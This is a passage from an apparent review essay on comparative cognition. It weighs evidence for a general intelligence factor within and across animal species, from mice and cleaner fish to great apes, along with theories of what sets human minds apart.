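| General learning, different specialities | Weak, zero or even negative |

Arslan and colleagues suggest separating the second row from the third by looking at traits other than cognition. If harmful mutations cause the general factor, test scores should also correlate with traits such as health and height, as they do in humans. That correlation is only modest evidence, because intelligent people may also take better care of their health. Arslan and colleagues also think studies of humans have not yet established that training one ability improves very different ones.

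Burkart and colleagues accept that a general factor alone does not prove general intelligence. They want researchers to check whether animals that score high on it are also better at reasoning, controlling their impulses and applying solutions from one domain to another. They think the evidence from mice and primates already favours some general ability, partly because species that do well on one kind of task tend to do well on others and to have larger brains. Ramus thinks shared building blocks would also explain this pattern. Kovacs and Conway object that the article is really about fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on stored answers. In humans, *g* also reflects vocabulary and other acquired knowledge, so a general factor in mice can hardly measure the same thing.

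Burkart and colleagues note in their response that the commentators also contradict one another. Some expect a general factor in any animal with a nervous system, while another doubts that anyone has found one outside humans. Burkart and colleagues try to turn these disputes into testable predictions.

Their own model fits a continuum better than a threshold. It suggests that species differ mainly in how much they rely on primary modules versus skills learned through general ability, rather than in whether they have general ability at all. There are also possibilities between a module and a general ability. Martins and Di Paolo give the example of the arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of nerve fibres that links areas for hearing with areas for control and is exceptionally well developed in humans. They argue that it greatly improved memory for speech and the processing of sequences, which matter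 for language, music and complicated actions. It did not improve everything, and chimpanzees seem to have better spatial memory than humans in some tests. A change like this could open up several domains fairly suddenly while leaving others as they were. Whether it would count as a threshold in general intelligence depends on how many domains we require such a threshold to open up.

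## Whether individual animals differ in one general ability

Researchers have tested mice, monkeys, dogs, birds, fish and apes to see whether animals that do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others. On average they do, but only weakly. In a meta-analysis by Poirier and colleagues, the average of 555 correlations between pairs of tests was 0.185, with a 95% interval from 0.087 to 0.287. In humans, the first component of a set of tests usually explains at least 40% of the variance, and for ten tests, 40% corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.33.

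An average over so many species and tasks could hide a strong general ability in some animals and none in others. Studies disagree a lot, but much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks and the method of calculation rather than from differences between the animals.

### Mice, tamarins and dogs

Laboratory mice provide the most consistent support for a general factor. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024) reviews experiments in which Louis Matzel and colleagues gave mice five learning tasks. Performance correlated positively across all five, and the first factor accounted for 38–43% of the variance. With five tasks, an average correlation of 0.23 to 0.29 is enough to produce a share of that size. Mice that did well on these tasks also tended to have better working memory, as people with high test scores do.

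Other mouse studies are less consistent. A team led by Galsworthy found a factor that explained 41% of the variance, but when Locurto and colleagues took six cognitive measures from 60 mice, the measures formed three separate pairs. *Investigating the relationship between physical cognitive tasks and a social cognitive task* (Blackburn, Ashton and colleagues, 2024) describes both results and reports the criticism that most tasks in mouse batteries depend on spatial cognition. If so, a mouse that is good at finding its way around could seem good at everything.

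Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009), in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, used a much wider range of tasks, but only 22 animals. They tested cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys, on 11 tasks that ranged from telling numbers apart to grabbing a swinging raisin. In one, a monkey watched food go behind the same barrier five times and then behind a different one, and had to look behind the new barrier rather than return to the old one out of habit. Every task correlated positively with the general factor, and these correlations, called loadings, ranged from 0.25 to 0.54.

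Positive loadings are weaker evidence here than they sound, because in the model Banerjee and colleagues used, a loading is the square root of a share of variance and so can't be negative. In a more informative check, they used each monkey's estimated general ability to predict which of two monkeys would do better on a task, and were right 64.5% of the time. Only about 2% of simulated data sets with no general ability did as well. So there probably is a general factor in these tamarins, but it's weak. The average squared loading suggests that it accounts for about 13% of the variance in a typical task.

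In the best dog study, *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition*, Bognár, Turcsán and colleagues (2024) chose their tasks more carefully. They tested 129 pet dogs on seven tasks and retested some of them within six months to see whether the results were repeatable. They dropped two tasks whose results were not repeatable, following a pointing hand and paying attention, and a measure of flexibility that was not related to the others. A common factor accounted for 30% of the variance in the remaining five measures, or 28% after removing the effect of age.

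Under the common factor, Bognár and colleagues found two narrower abilities, which correlated at 0.47. One was solving problems alone, such as getting food out of a box or remembering where it was, and the other was learning what earns a reward. Dropping measures that don't fit makes a factor look stronger, but this one also predicted performance in a separate test. In that test, 59 of the dogs had to learn which of two places to go to for food, and those with higher scores on the common factor needed fewer trials (a correlation of −0.42).

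### Pigeons, pheasants and magpies

In their own experiment, Flaim and Blaisdell tested 22 pigeons on four touchscreen tasks. The birds had to learn which pictures of food went with which pictures of animals, adjust as the rewarded picture repeatedly changed, remember a picture for up to eight seconds, and peck a lit circle quickly. When the analysis included all four tasks, the measures formed two clusters, and no component had positive loadings for every measure. When they left out the reaction-time task, all the remaining measures loaded positively on the first component, which accounted for 44–45% of the variance.

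The researchers left out reaction time because they could not separate the time a pigeon took to decide from the time it took to move. But the result is still fragile. Two of the four remaining measures came from the same memory task, and the picture-pairs task had a loading of only 0.25 at one stage of training and 0.16 at another. The pigeons also ranged in age from 1 to 18 years, and the older ones were slower to react.

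Age did not confound the pheasant study, *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, because the chicks hatched together and grew up in similar conditions. The 111 birds that completed every task learned whether green or blue marked the well containing a mealworm, and then learned the reverse. They later did the same with yellow and pink. A single factor explained 36% of the variance, more than expected by chance based on parallel analysis. But the average correlation between tasks was only 0.13. The speeds at which birds learned green from blue and yellow from pink correlated at just 0.06, although these tasks differed in little except the colours.

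A study of wild Australian magpies found that one component explained 65% of the variance in four non-social tasks, which once seemed to be one of the strongest general factors in any animal. Blackburn and colleagues later gave wild magpies three non-social tasks (learning colours, remembering places and judging amounts) and a social task, in which the bird watched a person hide cheese in one of eight wells. For the 36 birds that did all four tasks, the first component explained 41% of the variance. The social task loaded only 0.29 on this component but 0.90 on a second one.

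Blackburn and colleagues tentatively suggest that magpies have separate social and physical domains of cognition. The evidence is weak because there was only one social task, its demonstrator belonged to another species, and none of the six correlations was significant. The spatial memory scores must also have been very noisy, because the birds searched no better than chance on two of the three days that counted toward the scores.

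### The dispute over cleaner fish

Cleaner fish eat parasites off other reef fish, and are unusually clever for fish. Aellen, Burkart and Bshary (2022), in *No evidence for general intelligence in a fish*, caught 80 wild females on the Great Barrier Reef and got complete results from 69. The fish had to adapt when the rewarded plate changed, swim around a transparent barrier without bumping into it, and choose whichever plate had more black squares. The correlations between performance on each pair of tasks were 0.03, −0.14 and −0.05. With 69 fish, a true average correlation as high as 0.185 is unlikely.

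In a fourth task, a fish could keep eating flakes for as long as it left the tastier prawn alone. Like the barrier task, this required self-control, but fish that did well at one tended to do badly at the other (a correlation of −0.28).

Aellen and colleagues argue that a general factor cannot be an automatic result of having a brain, contrary to what some critics of Burkart's earlier work had suggested. They think fish, whose brains are about a tenth as large relative to body size as those of mammals or birds, may process information in a more modular way.

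Woodley of Menie, Peñaherrera-Aguirre and Sarraf (2023), in *Do Cleaner Fish (Labroides dimidiatus) Have General Cognitive Ability?*, reanalysed the same data and found a general factor. They averaged each fish's ranks with equal weights, rather than weights derived from the analysis, and correlated every task with that average. All the loadings were now positive. The factor accounted for 29.9% of the variance in three tasks, and 19.3% when they included the fourth.

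This method would find a factor almost anywhere, because each task is part of the average and so correlates with itself. A task's loading is

(1 + the sum of its correlations with the other tasks) / √(the sum of every number in the correlation table)

which is negative only if the task's correlations with the others add up to less than −1. For the number task, the top line is 1 − 0.14 − 0.05 = 0.81, the bottom line is √2.68 = 1.64, and the loading is 0.50, even though the task correlated negatively with both of the others. As with an ordinary first component, completely unrelated tasks still give the "factor" a free share of the variance, which is 33% for three tasks and 25% for four. The cleaner fish fell below both figures, so the reanalysis actually supports Aellen and colleagues.

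Woodley of Menie and colleagues advise caution about their factor because it accounts for less variance than a single task does. They also note that its share of the variance isn't significantly different from the average for 12 other species, but the share from four unrelated tasks wouldn't be either.

They have two better objections. The fish's scores on the number task varied very little, which would make any correlation with other tasks hard to detect. And a study of 80 Trinidadian guppies found a factor that explained 57% of the variance in three learning tasks, so a small brain does not rule out such a factor.

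Because working memory correlates with the general factor in other species, *Cleaner wrasse failed in early testing stages* predicted that cleaners would have little working memory. The fish failed the tests, but so early that the tests may not have suited them.

The share of variance can mislead even when nobody has chosen an odd method:

| Animal | Number tested | Measures | First component's share | Share if unrelated | Average correlation |
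|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigeons, without reaction time | 22 | 4 | 44% | 25% | 0.22 |
| Magpies | 36 | 4 | 41% | 25% | 0.09 |
| Cleaner fish | 69 | 3 | 38.5% | 33% | −0.05 |
| Pheasants | 111 | 4 | 36% | 25% | 0.13 |

By the share alone, cleaner fish would have a stronger general factor than pheasants. The magpie correlations use Kendall's measure, which tends to give lower figures than the other measures, but this doesn't affect the comparison between pheasants and fish.

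### Great apes

In 2010, Esther Herrmann, Josep Call and others compared 106 chimpanzees with 105 two-year-old children on 15 tasks, some about the physical world and some about dealing with others. In both species, the tasks that involved keeping track of a reward's location formed a spatial factor. The chimpanzees had one other factor, which covered quantities, causes and communication. The children had two others, one physical and one social. Herrmann and colleagues took this as evidence that humans share many skills with other apes but have evolved some specialised social ones.

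Neither species had a single factor in this analysis, but either could still have a general ability. Bognár and colleagues made the same point about earlier studies of dogs, which found several factors but did not test whether they were correlated. Bohn and colleagues add that nobody knew how reliable the tasks in the earlier ape studies were. If a task measures an ability badly, its results will seem unrelated to those of other tasks even when the abilities are related.

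Völter, Reindl and colleagues (2022), in *The structure of executive functions in preschool children and chimpanzees*, looked for general ability in the processes that control attention and behaviour, where one might most expect to find it. They tested 55 chimpanzees and 185 children aged three to five on nine tasks, three each for working memory, inhibition and shifting attention. In one inhibition task, the chimpanzees had to choose an opaque box over a transparent one holding food they could see but not reach, and they did so only 16% of the time.

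Correlations between the tasks were low to moderate, and tasks meant to measure the same process did not group together. For the chimpanzees, no model with shared factors fitted significantly better than one that treated all nine tasks as unrelated. Völter and colleagues then left out three tasks that were unsuitable for factor analysis and found one factor, which explained 19% of the variance. The shifting tasks and the remaining memory task loaded positively on it, but the inhibition tasks did not.

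The children's results weaken this evidence against a general ability. Their common factor explained only 16% of the variance, although children do show a general factor on ordinary intelligence tests. If this battery could barely detect a general ability in humans, it could easily have missed one in chimpanzees. Völter and colleagues suggest another possible explanation, that tests for adults produce a clearer general factor partly because the tests resemble one another. Many of them require reading or arithmetic, whereas the team made the nine tasks in this study as different from each other as they could.

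Bohn and colleagues dealt with the reliability problem by testing the same 43 apes every two weeks for a year and a half. This let them separate lasting differences between apes from passing ones, such as an ape being distracted that day, and from measurement error. Reliability, the share of the variation that is not error, was about 0.75 or higher for most tasks, but only 0.47 for choosing the larger of two amounts of food. More than 75% of the reliable variation came from lasting differences rather than passing ones.

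They then correlated the lasting parts, which removes most of the effect of error. In the first half of the study, only one correlation was clearly above zero. Apes that were good at choosing the larger amount were also good at the task with the silent cup. This correlation appeared again in the second half. Four more also appeared, partly because the team had added a task in which the ape could wait 20 seconds for a bigger reward. How well an ape followed a person's gaze was mostly only weakly related to its performance on the other tasks.

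Some of this pattern could come from mixing species. The group included 24 chimpanzees, eight bonobos, six gorillas and five orangutans. The orangutans seemed to do best on the nonsocial tasks and worse on gaze following. A few animals that are good at all the nonsocial tasks can make scores on those tasks correlate across the whole sample, even if the scores don't correlate within each species. Bohn and colleagues had too few apes of most species to check this, and they say it would be premature to conclude that the tasks share a cognitive process.

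A similar study from 2026, *Individual Differences in Great Ape Cognition Across Time and Domains*, found a clearer division between social and nonsocial tasks. It tested 48 apes, from the same number of species as the earlier study, on six tasks in 10 sessions, again over a year and a half. It also included data from other tasks the same apes had done. Nonsocial tasks had substantial positive correlations with each other, but social tasks did not correlate with the nonsocial ones or with each other.

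This is evidence against a general ability that covers everything an ape does, but it also counts against a single social module, which should have made the social tasks correlate with each other. Perhaps apes have several unrelated social skills, or perhaps the tasks don't measure social skill very well. In the 2023 study, a person repeatedly looked up at a ceiling with nothing interesting on it, and the apes looked up less often over time. An ape that soon stopped looking would get a low score for gaze following, but it may just have learned quickly that there was nothing to see.

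### What else could make scores rise together

Repeated testing can rule out the effects of a good or bad day, but some apes may always be hungrier, keener or more attentive than others, and Bohn and colleagues accept that this might explain their correlations. It would also fit the odd position of gaze following among the five tasks, since it was the only one with no food at stake. But an ape desperate for food should be worse at waiting for a larger helping, and performance on the waiting task still seemed to correlate with performance on other nonsocial tasks. So attentiveness is a more plausible alternative to a general ability than hunger is.

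Some direct evidence from magpies counts against motivation as an explanation. Blackburn and colleagues measured the birds' weight, how hard and how efficiently they foraged, and how quickly they approached each task. None of these predicted their scores.

How quickly an animal approaches a task is also a rough measure of boldness, and a timid animal may fail a test that it never properly attempts. Boldness seems to be a bigger problem in dogs. The common factor that Bognár and colleagues found correlated moderately with how active a dog was in a strange room (0.47) and with its preference for new objects (0.46). An active, curious dog might do better on a puzzle box without being any cleverer. But a curious dog may also have learned more over its lifetime, and the correlations can't show whether curiosity contributes to general ability in this way or only improves test scores.

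The third rival explanation is that the tests measure only associative learning, such as learning that a particular colour means food. Most tasks that researchers give animals involve some learning of this kind. The pheasant study does not claim to have found general intelligence, and calls its factor *a*, for associative learning, instead of *g*.

Bohn and colleagues' apes did the same tasks for the same rewards hundreds of times, so they had plenty of opportunity to learn by association. Most scores stayed about the same, and the late improvement on the silent-cup task came mainly from a few chimpanzees that got better rather suddenly. One might expect learning by association alone to produce steady improvement in every ape, but Bohn and colleagues do not think these results rule out an explanation based on association.

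Associative learning does not obviously count against generality either. An animal that could quickly learn associations between any sights, sounds, places and rewards would have quite a general ability in the learning sense, even if it could not reason at all. The pheasant study does not show even this ability, because every task was about colours.

### What could hide a general ability

Unreliable tasks make correlations look smaller than they are. The relationship is

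observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one task × reliability of the other)

If two abilities really correlate at 0.5, but the tasks that measure them have reliabilities of 0.75 and 0.47, like the better and worse tasks in Bohn and colleagues' study, the observed correlation will be about 0.30. Woodley of Menie and colleagues think unreliability is the most likely reason for the low average correlation that Poirier and colleagues found. If a typical task had a reliability of 0.5, the true average would be 0.37, about as high as in some sets of human tests.

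They could be right, since Völter and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the repeatability of animal tasks was typically low to moderate. Among the pheasants, for example, a bird's score at learning one pair of colours barely predicted its score with another pair, so we can't expect it to predict the bird's memory or self-control well.

But unreliable tests don't explain every negative result. Unreliability shrinks correlations toward zero without reversing them, so it can't explain why cleaner fish that did better on one test of self-control tended to do worse on the other. It also doesn't easily explain the result for gaze following, which was one of the more reliable tasks in the 2023 ape study.

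Small samples are an even more common problem. Bohn and colleagues report that the median study of primate cognition has seven animals. A researcher would need about 230 animals to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.185, and Völter and colleagues cite a recommendation of 250 for work of this kind. None of the studies of apes, monkeys, dogs, birds or fish described here has a sample near that size, except by pooling results. A single study that finds no significant correlation between two tasks is therefore very weak evidence that there is none.

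Small samples can also make a general factor look stronger than it is, and researchers may be more eager to publish results that show one than results with no clear pattern. So the pooled average is a better guide than either the 65% from one group of magpies or the negative results from one group of chimpanzees.

### Where the evidence supports a single factor

The results by species are fairly favourable to some general factor. According to Aellen and colleagues, the pooled correlations from Poirier and colleagues were significantly positive in all four mammals and in five of the seven birds. In fish, the results for guppies and cleaner fish conflict.

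A species with a larger general factor is not necessarily more intelligent. In the table of 12 species that Woodley of Menie and colleagues compiled, the factor is largest in magpies and guppies, where it explains 65% and 57% of the variance, and smallest in chimpanzees and dogs, where it explains 19% and 17%. Much of this difference probably reflects the number of tasks and how similar they were.

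Whether animals' scores on different tasks correlate seems to depend more on the kind of task than on the species. Mice that do well on one learning task tend to do well on others, and dogs that learn well tend to do well on memory and problem-solving. In great apes, scores for judging amounts, waiting for a reward and working out where food is also correlate. Results for self-control are less consistent. In tamarins, the two tasks with the highest loadings both required holding back an obvious response, but in chimpanzees inhibition was separate from the other abilities.

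Social tasks are the clearest exception, at least in apes, where several did not correlate with any other task. Magpies may be similar, but that rests on one task. Most other animal studies did not include social tasks, so a factor that looks general in a mouse or a robin may cover only physical problems. The evidence from apes supports a fairly broad ability to solve nonsocial problems, which may partly be attentiveness, but it does not yet support one ability that covers all problems.

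## How species differ, and the gap between apes and humans

Individual chimpanzees may not differ much in general ability, but chimpanzees as a species could still have more of it than lemurs do. To find out, researchers compare the average scores of species instead of individual scores. If species that do well on one kind of task tend to do well on others, the averages will also have a general factor, which Burkart and colleagues call *G* to distinguish it from the *g* found among individuals of one species.

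### Why a factor between species is a different thing

*g* and *G* can have quite different causes, so either can exist without the other. A gene that every chimpanzee carries cannot contribute to *g* in chimpanzees, but it may be part of the reason chimpanzees outperform lemurs. Illness or a poor upbringing may lower one chimpanzee's scores on every test, and so contribute to *g*, but we would learn nothing about the species from that.

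*G* can appear even if no animal has a general ability. Suppose minds consist entirely of separate modules, each solving one task, and evolution always adds them in the same order. In the table, 1 means a species can do a task and 0 means it can't.

| Species | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
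| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| F | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first component of these scores explains 60% of the variance, although no module helps with more than one task. Burkart and colleagues call this possibility cumulative modularity. They think it is unlikely, partly because they would not expect a *G* of this kind to correlate with brain size. But it could if each extra module needed extra brain tissue.

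The size of *G* also depends on which species a researcher chooses. Suppose that species differ in a general ability with variance *V*, and that in each domain they also differ in a separate, specific ability with variance *S*. The correlation between species' true averages in any two domains is then

V/(V + S)

A study that includes both apes and lemurs will have a large *V*, so the correlation will be high. In a study of ten kinds of macaque, *V* will be small, and the specific differences may hide it.

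### Evidence that some primates do better across the board

Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006), in *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?*, pooled published experiments on 24 genera (groups of closely related species) of nonhuman primates. The experiments covered nine kinds of problem, such as pulling whichever string had food tied to it, picking the odd object out of three, and remembering where food was hidden. Scores from different laboratories are hard to compare, so the team ranked genera against each other only when the procedures were nearly identical and the animals had similar backgrounds. This produced 30 sets of rankings. In their model, a genus's performance in an experiment is

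performance = θ + η + ε

where θ is its general ability, η is any special strength or weakness at that kind of problem, and ε is random error. None of the special strengths or weaknesses was statistically significant. Ordering the genera by θ alone reproduced 194 of 229 pairwise rankings, or 84.7%, and including η reproduced no more. The great apes did better than every other group.

Later articles sometimes report this as 85% of the variance, which is a different quantity and can't be compared with the 40% typical of human tests. The result is also less impressive than it looks, because Deaner and colleagues fitted the model to the same rankings it reproduced. With 24 abilities to adjust, the model would get more than half of the rankings right even if they were random. Some of the data are also very thin. Two papers from 1932 ranked 12 genera by memory for hidden food, enough for at least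 52 pairwise rankings, but seven of the genera were represented by a single animal each.

Reader, Hager and Laland (2011), in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, studied behaviour outside such experiments. They searched more than 4,000 articles, published over 75 years, for reports of primates inventing new behaviours, learning from each other, using tools and extracting hidden food, and added an existing collection of reports of deception. Across 62 species, all ten correlations between the five measures were positive, with an average of 0.60, and the first component explained 65% of the variance. Across individuals within an animal species, correlations between measures average only 0.185.

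Chimpanzees and gorillas may both be clever because their common ancestor was, so related species are not independent evidence. Reader and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the differences that arose after lineages split, and the first component still explained 53% of the variance. High scores seem to have evolved at least four times, in apes, baboons, macaques and capuchin monkeys. This is compatible with a continuum, since several lineages could have moved along it separately, but it is hard to reconcile with a ladder that leads up to humans.

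Fernandes, Woodley and te Nijenhuis (2014), in *Differences in cognitive abilities among primates are concentrated on G*, found a very similar figure, 62%. They used largely the same data, so their result adds little independent support.

### Research effort, reporting and bodies

One problem with counting published observations is that people watch some species much more than others. In the primate records, according to Lefebvre, common chimpanzees account for 60% of all innovations, and the great apes together for 75%. Chimpanzees, orangutans and capuchins account for 96% of the tool use. A species that attracts many researchers will have more reports of every kind, so research effort alone could produce a general factor.

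Reader and colleagues corrected for differences in how much each species is studied. They used the number of articles about a species to estimate how many reports to expect, then subtracted that estimate from the actual number. Chimpanzees still scored about four standard deviations above the primate average on innovation. The general factor also remained when the team excluded the great apes, whose observers may be too quick to see their behavior as intelligent.

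Field reports can also miss an ability that a species has. Nobody published an observation of wild gorillas using tools until 2005, and rooks use tools in captivity but apparently not in the wild. Laboratory results are a useful check because they don't depend on how much field researchers study a species. The field scores of Reader and colleagues accounted for 36% of the variance in an index of laboratory performance, or 23% after correction for ancestry.

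Laboratory tests have a different weakness, which is that they suit some bodies better than others. Nearly all the experiments that Deaner and colleagues used required hands and good eyesight. Lemurs and their relatives see less sharply than monkeys, which could easily matter when they must work out which of several crossed strings leads to food. The apparatus can also put some species at a disadvantage. In one experiment, macaques beat all three kinds of great ape, but the objects were inside clear plastic bins, which later work showed are very distracting to some species.

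Differences in the animals' bodies don't seem to fully explain the differences in their performance, though. In many of the experiments, nearly all the animals first showed they could uncover a dish of food, and differences appeared only when the researchers made the problem harder, for example by adding a delay. Macaques see about as well as apes but still did worse on most problems. Nobody had tested whether lemurs would do better with smells, and none of the tasks was social, so the factor may apply only to visual problems about the physical world.

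### Brain size

If *G* reflects something real about brains, species with larger or better brains should have more of it. Reader and colleagues tried four measures of the brain. The table gives the share of variance that each measure had in common with *G*:

| Brain measure | Across species | After correction for ancestry |
|---|---|---|
| Neocortex relative to the rest of the brain | 35% | 27% |
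| Neocortex and striatum relative to the brainstem | 55% | 25% |
| Neocortex volume (logarithm) | 55% | 19% |
| Neocortex beyond what the rest of the brain predicts | 1% | 3% |

Three of the four measures show a clear link, though it weakens after correction for ancestry. The fourth shows almost no link. Reader and colleagues consider it a poor measure, but a sceptic could fairly reply that the result depends heavily on the choice of measure. Lefebvre describes earlier work on primates in which brain size accounted for only 13–18% of the variance in innovation, tool use and social learning after correction for ancestry.

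It is also unclear whether to correct for body size. In primates, a follow-up by Deaner's team found that overall brain size predicted performance better than brain size relative to the body. In birds, relative brain size is the better predictor, because ostriches and emus have large brains by bird standards but are not very inventive. In a news release from Grand Valley State University, Deaner said that "completely controlling for body size is almost certainly a mistake", but that some correction is probably necessary. Without any correction, we would expect elephants and whales to be smarter than people.

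### Seven species on the same tasks

Pooled data from old experiments have gaps because few species were given the same tasks. Amici, Barney and colleagues (2012), in *A Modular Mind?*, avoided these gaps by analysing results from 99 animals that had done similar versions of 17 tasks. The animals were chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas, orangutans, spider monkeys, capuchins and long-tailed macaques. The tasks covered four domains: resisting a tempting response, remembering where food was, following food under cups that switched places, and choosing the cloth or string that would bring food within reach.

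The species did not rank in the same order in every domain, as they would if *G* alone explained their differences. Capuchins beat macaques at choosing the right cloth or string but lost to them at following the cups. Spider monkeys were the best of the seven species at the cloths and strings, and orangutans were the best at holding back. Differences between species that held across all domains accounted for 17% of the variance, and differences specific to a domain accounted for another 17%. The remaining 66% was error, probably in part because each animal got only one to six trials on most tasks.

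Amici and colleagues conclude that primate minds are at least partly modular, and Burkart and colleagues list the study as evidence against *G*. But the results fit *G* better than this suggests. By the formula above, if *V* and *S* are both 17%, species' true averages in any two domains should correlate at 0.5. When the team used the ranks of species averages instead of individual trials, the figures were 24% and 32%, which implies a correlation of 0.43. Both correlations are fairly close to the average of 0.60 in the field observations. The study is good evidence that one factor isn't enough, but it doesn't show that there is no general factor.

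These figures are rough. Seven species are too few to estimate *G* precisely, and the margin of error on the 17% for general differences was about 9 percentage points. The experimenters may also have influenced the results, because four of the six collected data in only one domain. If one of those four got unusually good performances from some animals, their species would have looked specialised. However, one person tested all three monkey species, and domain-specific differences among them still accounted for 13%.

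Burkart and colleagues add that the seven species may be too similar in general ability for *G* to show up. Amici and colleagues reply that this similarity could just as easily have made a general factor more prominent. Burkart's team seems to have the stronger argument, because a narrow range lowers *V* without necessarily lowering *S*. The choice of tasks also matters. Deaner's analysis included tool use, at which great apes excel, and had almost no tests of impulse control.

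Primates seem to differ both in a fairly general ability and in specific skills. These studies show no sign of a threshold among nonhuman primates, and the most plausible place for one is between apes and humans.

### Young children compared with apes

Adult humans have language and years of schooling, so comparing them with apes tells us little about how the two kinds of mind start out. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans have evolved specialized skills of social cognition*, compared apes with very young children. They tested 32 orangutans, along with the same chimpanzees and children whose individual differences the team analysed in 2010. Some tasks were physical and involved space, quantities and causes. Others were social and involved learning from a demonstration, communicating, and understanding what someone else was looking at or trying to do.

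The children and chimpanzees did about equally well on the physical tasks, and both did better than the orangutans. On the social tasks, the children succeeded about three-quarters of the time and the apes about a third. In one social task, an experimenter showed how to open a plastic tube with a reward inside. The children copied the method, while the apes tended to bite the tube or try to break it.

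There are several reasons to be cautious about Herrmann and colleagues' conclusion that humans evolved special social skills rather than more intelligence of every kind. The apes, unlike the children, watched a demonstrator of another species. The children had also grown up among people who pointed things out and showed them how things worked. Russell, Lyn and colleagues (2011) found that apes raised in a similarly rich environment did much better than other captive apes, especially at communication, and scored about as well as the children had.

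The tasks may also be too crude to measure general ability. Macaques and baboons later did about as well as apes on most of them, and *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. If the tasks can hardly distinguish a chimpanzee from a raven, a tie between chimpanzees and toddlers on the physical ones doesn't show that their minds are equally powerful.

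Age is also a problem. The chimpanzees were 10 years old on average, and the children would go on to learn far more about the physical world than any chimpanzee. The experiment suggests the social advantage appears early, but doesn't show whether it causes everything that comes later.

### A new kind of thought

In *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argue that Darwin was wrong to think human and animal minds differ only in degree. They accept that many animals can learn relations they can perceive, such as that two pictures look alike. But they argue that only humans can reason about relations between relations, as in an analogy, or about things nobody can see, such as forces and beliefs.

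Part of their evidence is that animals often pass tests of abstract thought using methods that don't require it. Pigeons can learn to give one response when all the pictures in a display are the same and another when they are all different. They do well with 16 pictures but much worse with only a few, which suggests that they respond to how varied the display looks. People, by contrast, can easily judge whether two pictures are the same.

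*Symbols and Mental Programs* (2022), by Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues, makes the related proposal that humans alone store patterns as short mental programs built from symbols, much as "repeat four times: draw a side, turn right" describes a square. In an experiment by Dehaene's group, people found the odd shape among six four-sided figures more easily when the other five were regular, such as squares, than when they were irregular. This was true of French adults, young children, and Himba adults in Namibia with little or no schooling. Baboons learned to find odd pictures, but regular shapes did not help them.

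Both proposals imply a threshold in mechanism, because a mind either has the new kind of representation or lacks it. They also imply a threshold in some abilities, since no amount of ordinary animal cognition would be enough to draw analogies or do geometry. The abilities might still have improved slowly after the mechanism appeared.

The main problem with the claim that only humans have this mechanism is that animals keep passing the tests for it. A few baboons have learned to match pairs of pictures by whether the two pictures in each pair were the same or different, which is a relation between relations, although it took them thousands of trials. In 2025, Andreas Nieder's laboratory reported that two crows could pick out an odd shape and did better when the other shapes were regular. Defenders of the claim can say that these animals used a simpler trick, and sometimes they will be right.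 But the claim is hard to test if every animal that passes is assumed to have used a trick.

A failure can also have more than one explanation. An animal that understands relations might still fail to compare two pairs of objects because it lacks the memory to keep four objects and two relations in mind.

### More capacity in a similar brain

In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) argue that differences in general information processing confound the evidence for a special human faculty. This is their main objection to theories that propose one. In their view, evolution increased how much information the brain could process and share between systems such as memory, attention and learning. A Carnegie Mellon University news release contrasts this view with "silver bullet" theories, which attribute human intelligence to one feature,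 such as tool use or social reasoning.

Suzana Herculano-Houzel's neuron counts are some of the best evidence for this kind of view. She dissolves brain tissue into a uniform liquid and counts the cell nuclei in samples of it. By her estimate, a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly what one would expect for a primate brain that size, so in this respect it is an ordinary primate brain made larger. About 16 billion of the neurons are in the cerebral cortex, around twice as many as she estimates for other great apes.

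Her counts also help with the puzzle about elephants. An African elephant's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human brain, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which coordinates movement among other things, and fewer than 6 billion are in the cortex. Whales are harder to explain, since another team estimated that the pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice the human number. If that estimate is right, the number of cortical neurons can't by itself explain human intelligence.

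In this account, the underlying mechanism has no threshold, and Cantlon and Piantadosi call it a theory of strict evolutionary continuity. But a gradual increase in capacity can produce a sharp change in a particular ability. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of recognising the pattern ABAB. An animal that can remember only three items will never see that the pattern repeats, while an animal that can remember four may. Each such ability has its own threshold, which may depend on a different amount of memory. Someone who tested only one ability might think that a new kind of mind had appeared, when a broader set of tests would show many small steps.

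The best objection is that human advantages look too uneven to come from a general increase in capacity. A larger capacity ought to help with physical problems as well as social ones, but the toddlers in Herrmann's study were ahead only on the social ones. That result isn't decisive, because their brains were still immature. Chimpanzees also seem to match or beat people on some tests of spatial memory. The capacity explanation also risks being circular, because almost any human success could count as a sign of greater capacity. To avoid this, researchers would need to measure capacity independently, in neurons or in bits, and predict which tasks each species will fail.

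### Culture that accumulates

A third group of researchers thinks that much of the gap lies between societies rather than between individual minds. Michael Tomasello compares human culture to a ratchet. People learn techniques from others, sometimes improve them, and pass them on, so later generations start with techniques that nobody could have developed alone. Joseph Henrich goes further and attributes human brilliance to sharing information in communities across generations, according to Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023). *What Makes Us Smart* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) calls the result a collective brain.

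Experiments support the idea that people are unusually good at building on each other's solutions. In 2012, Lewis Dean and colleagues gave groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchins a puzzle box with three stages, each harder than the last and with a better reward. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children reached the last stage within two and a half hours. Only one of 33 chimpanzees reached it in 30 hours, and no capuchin reached it in 53. The children who did well had often copied, taught or helped each other, while the animals mostly worked for themselves.

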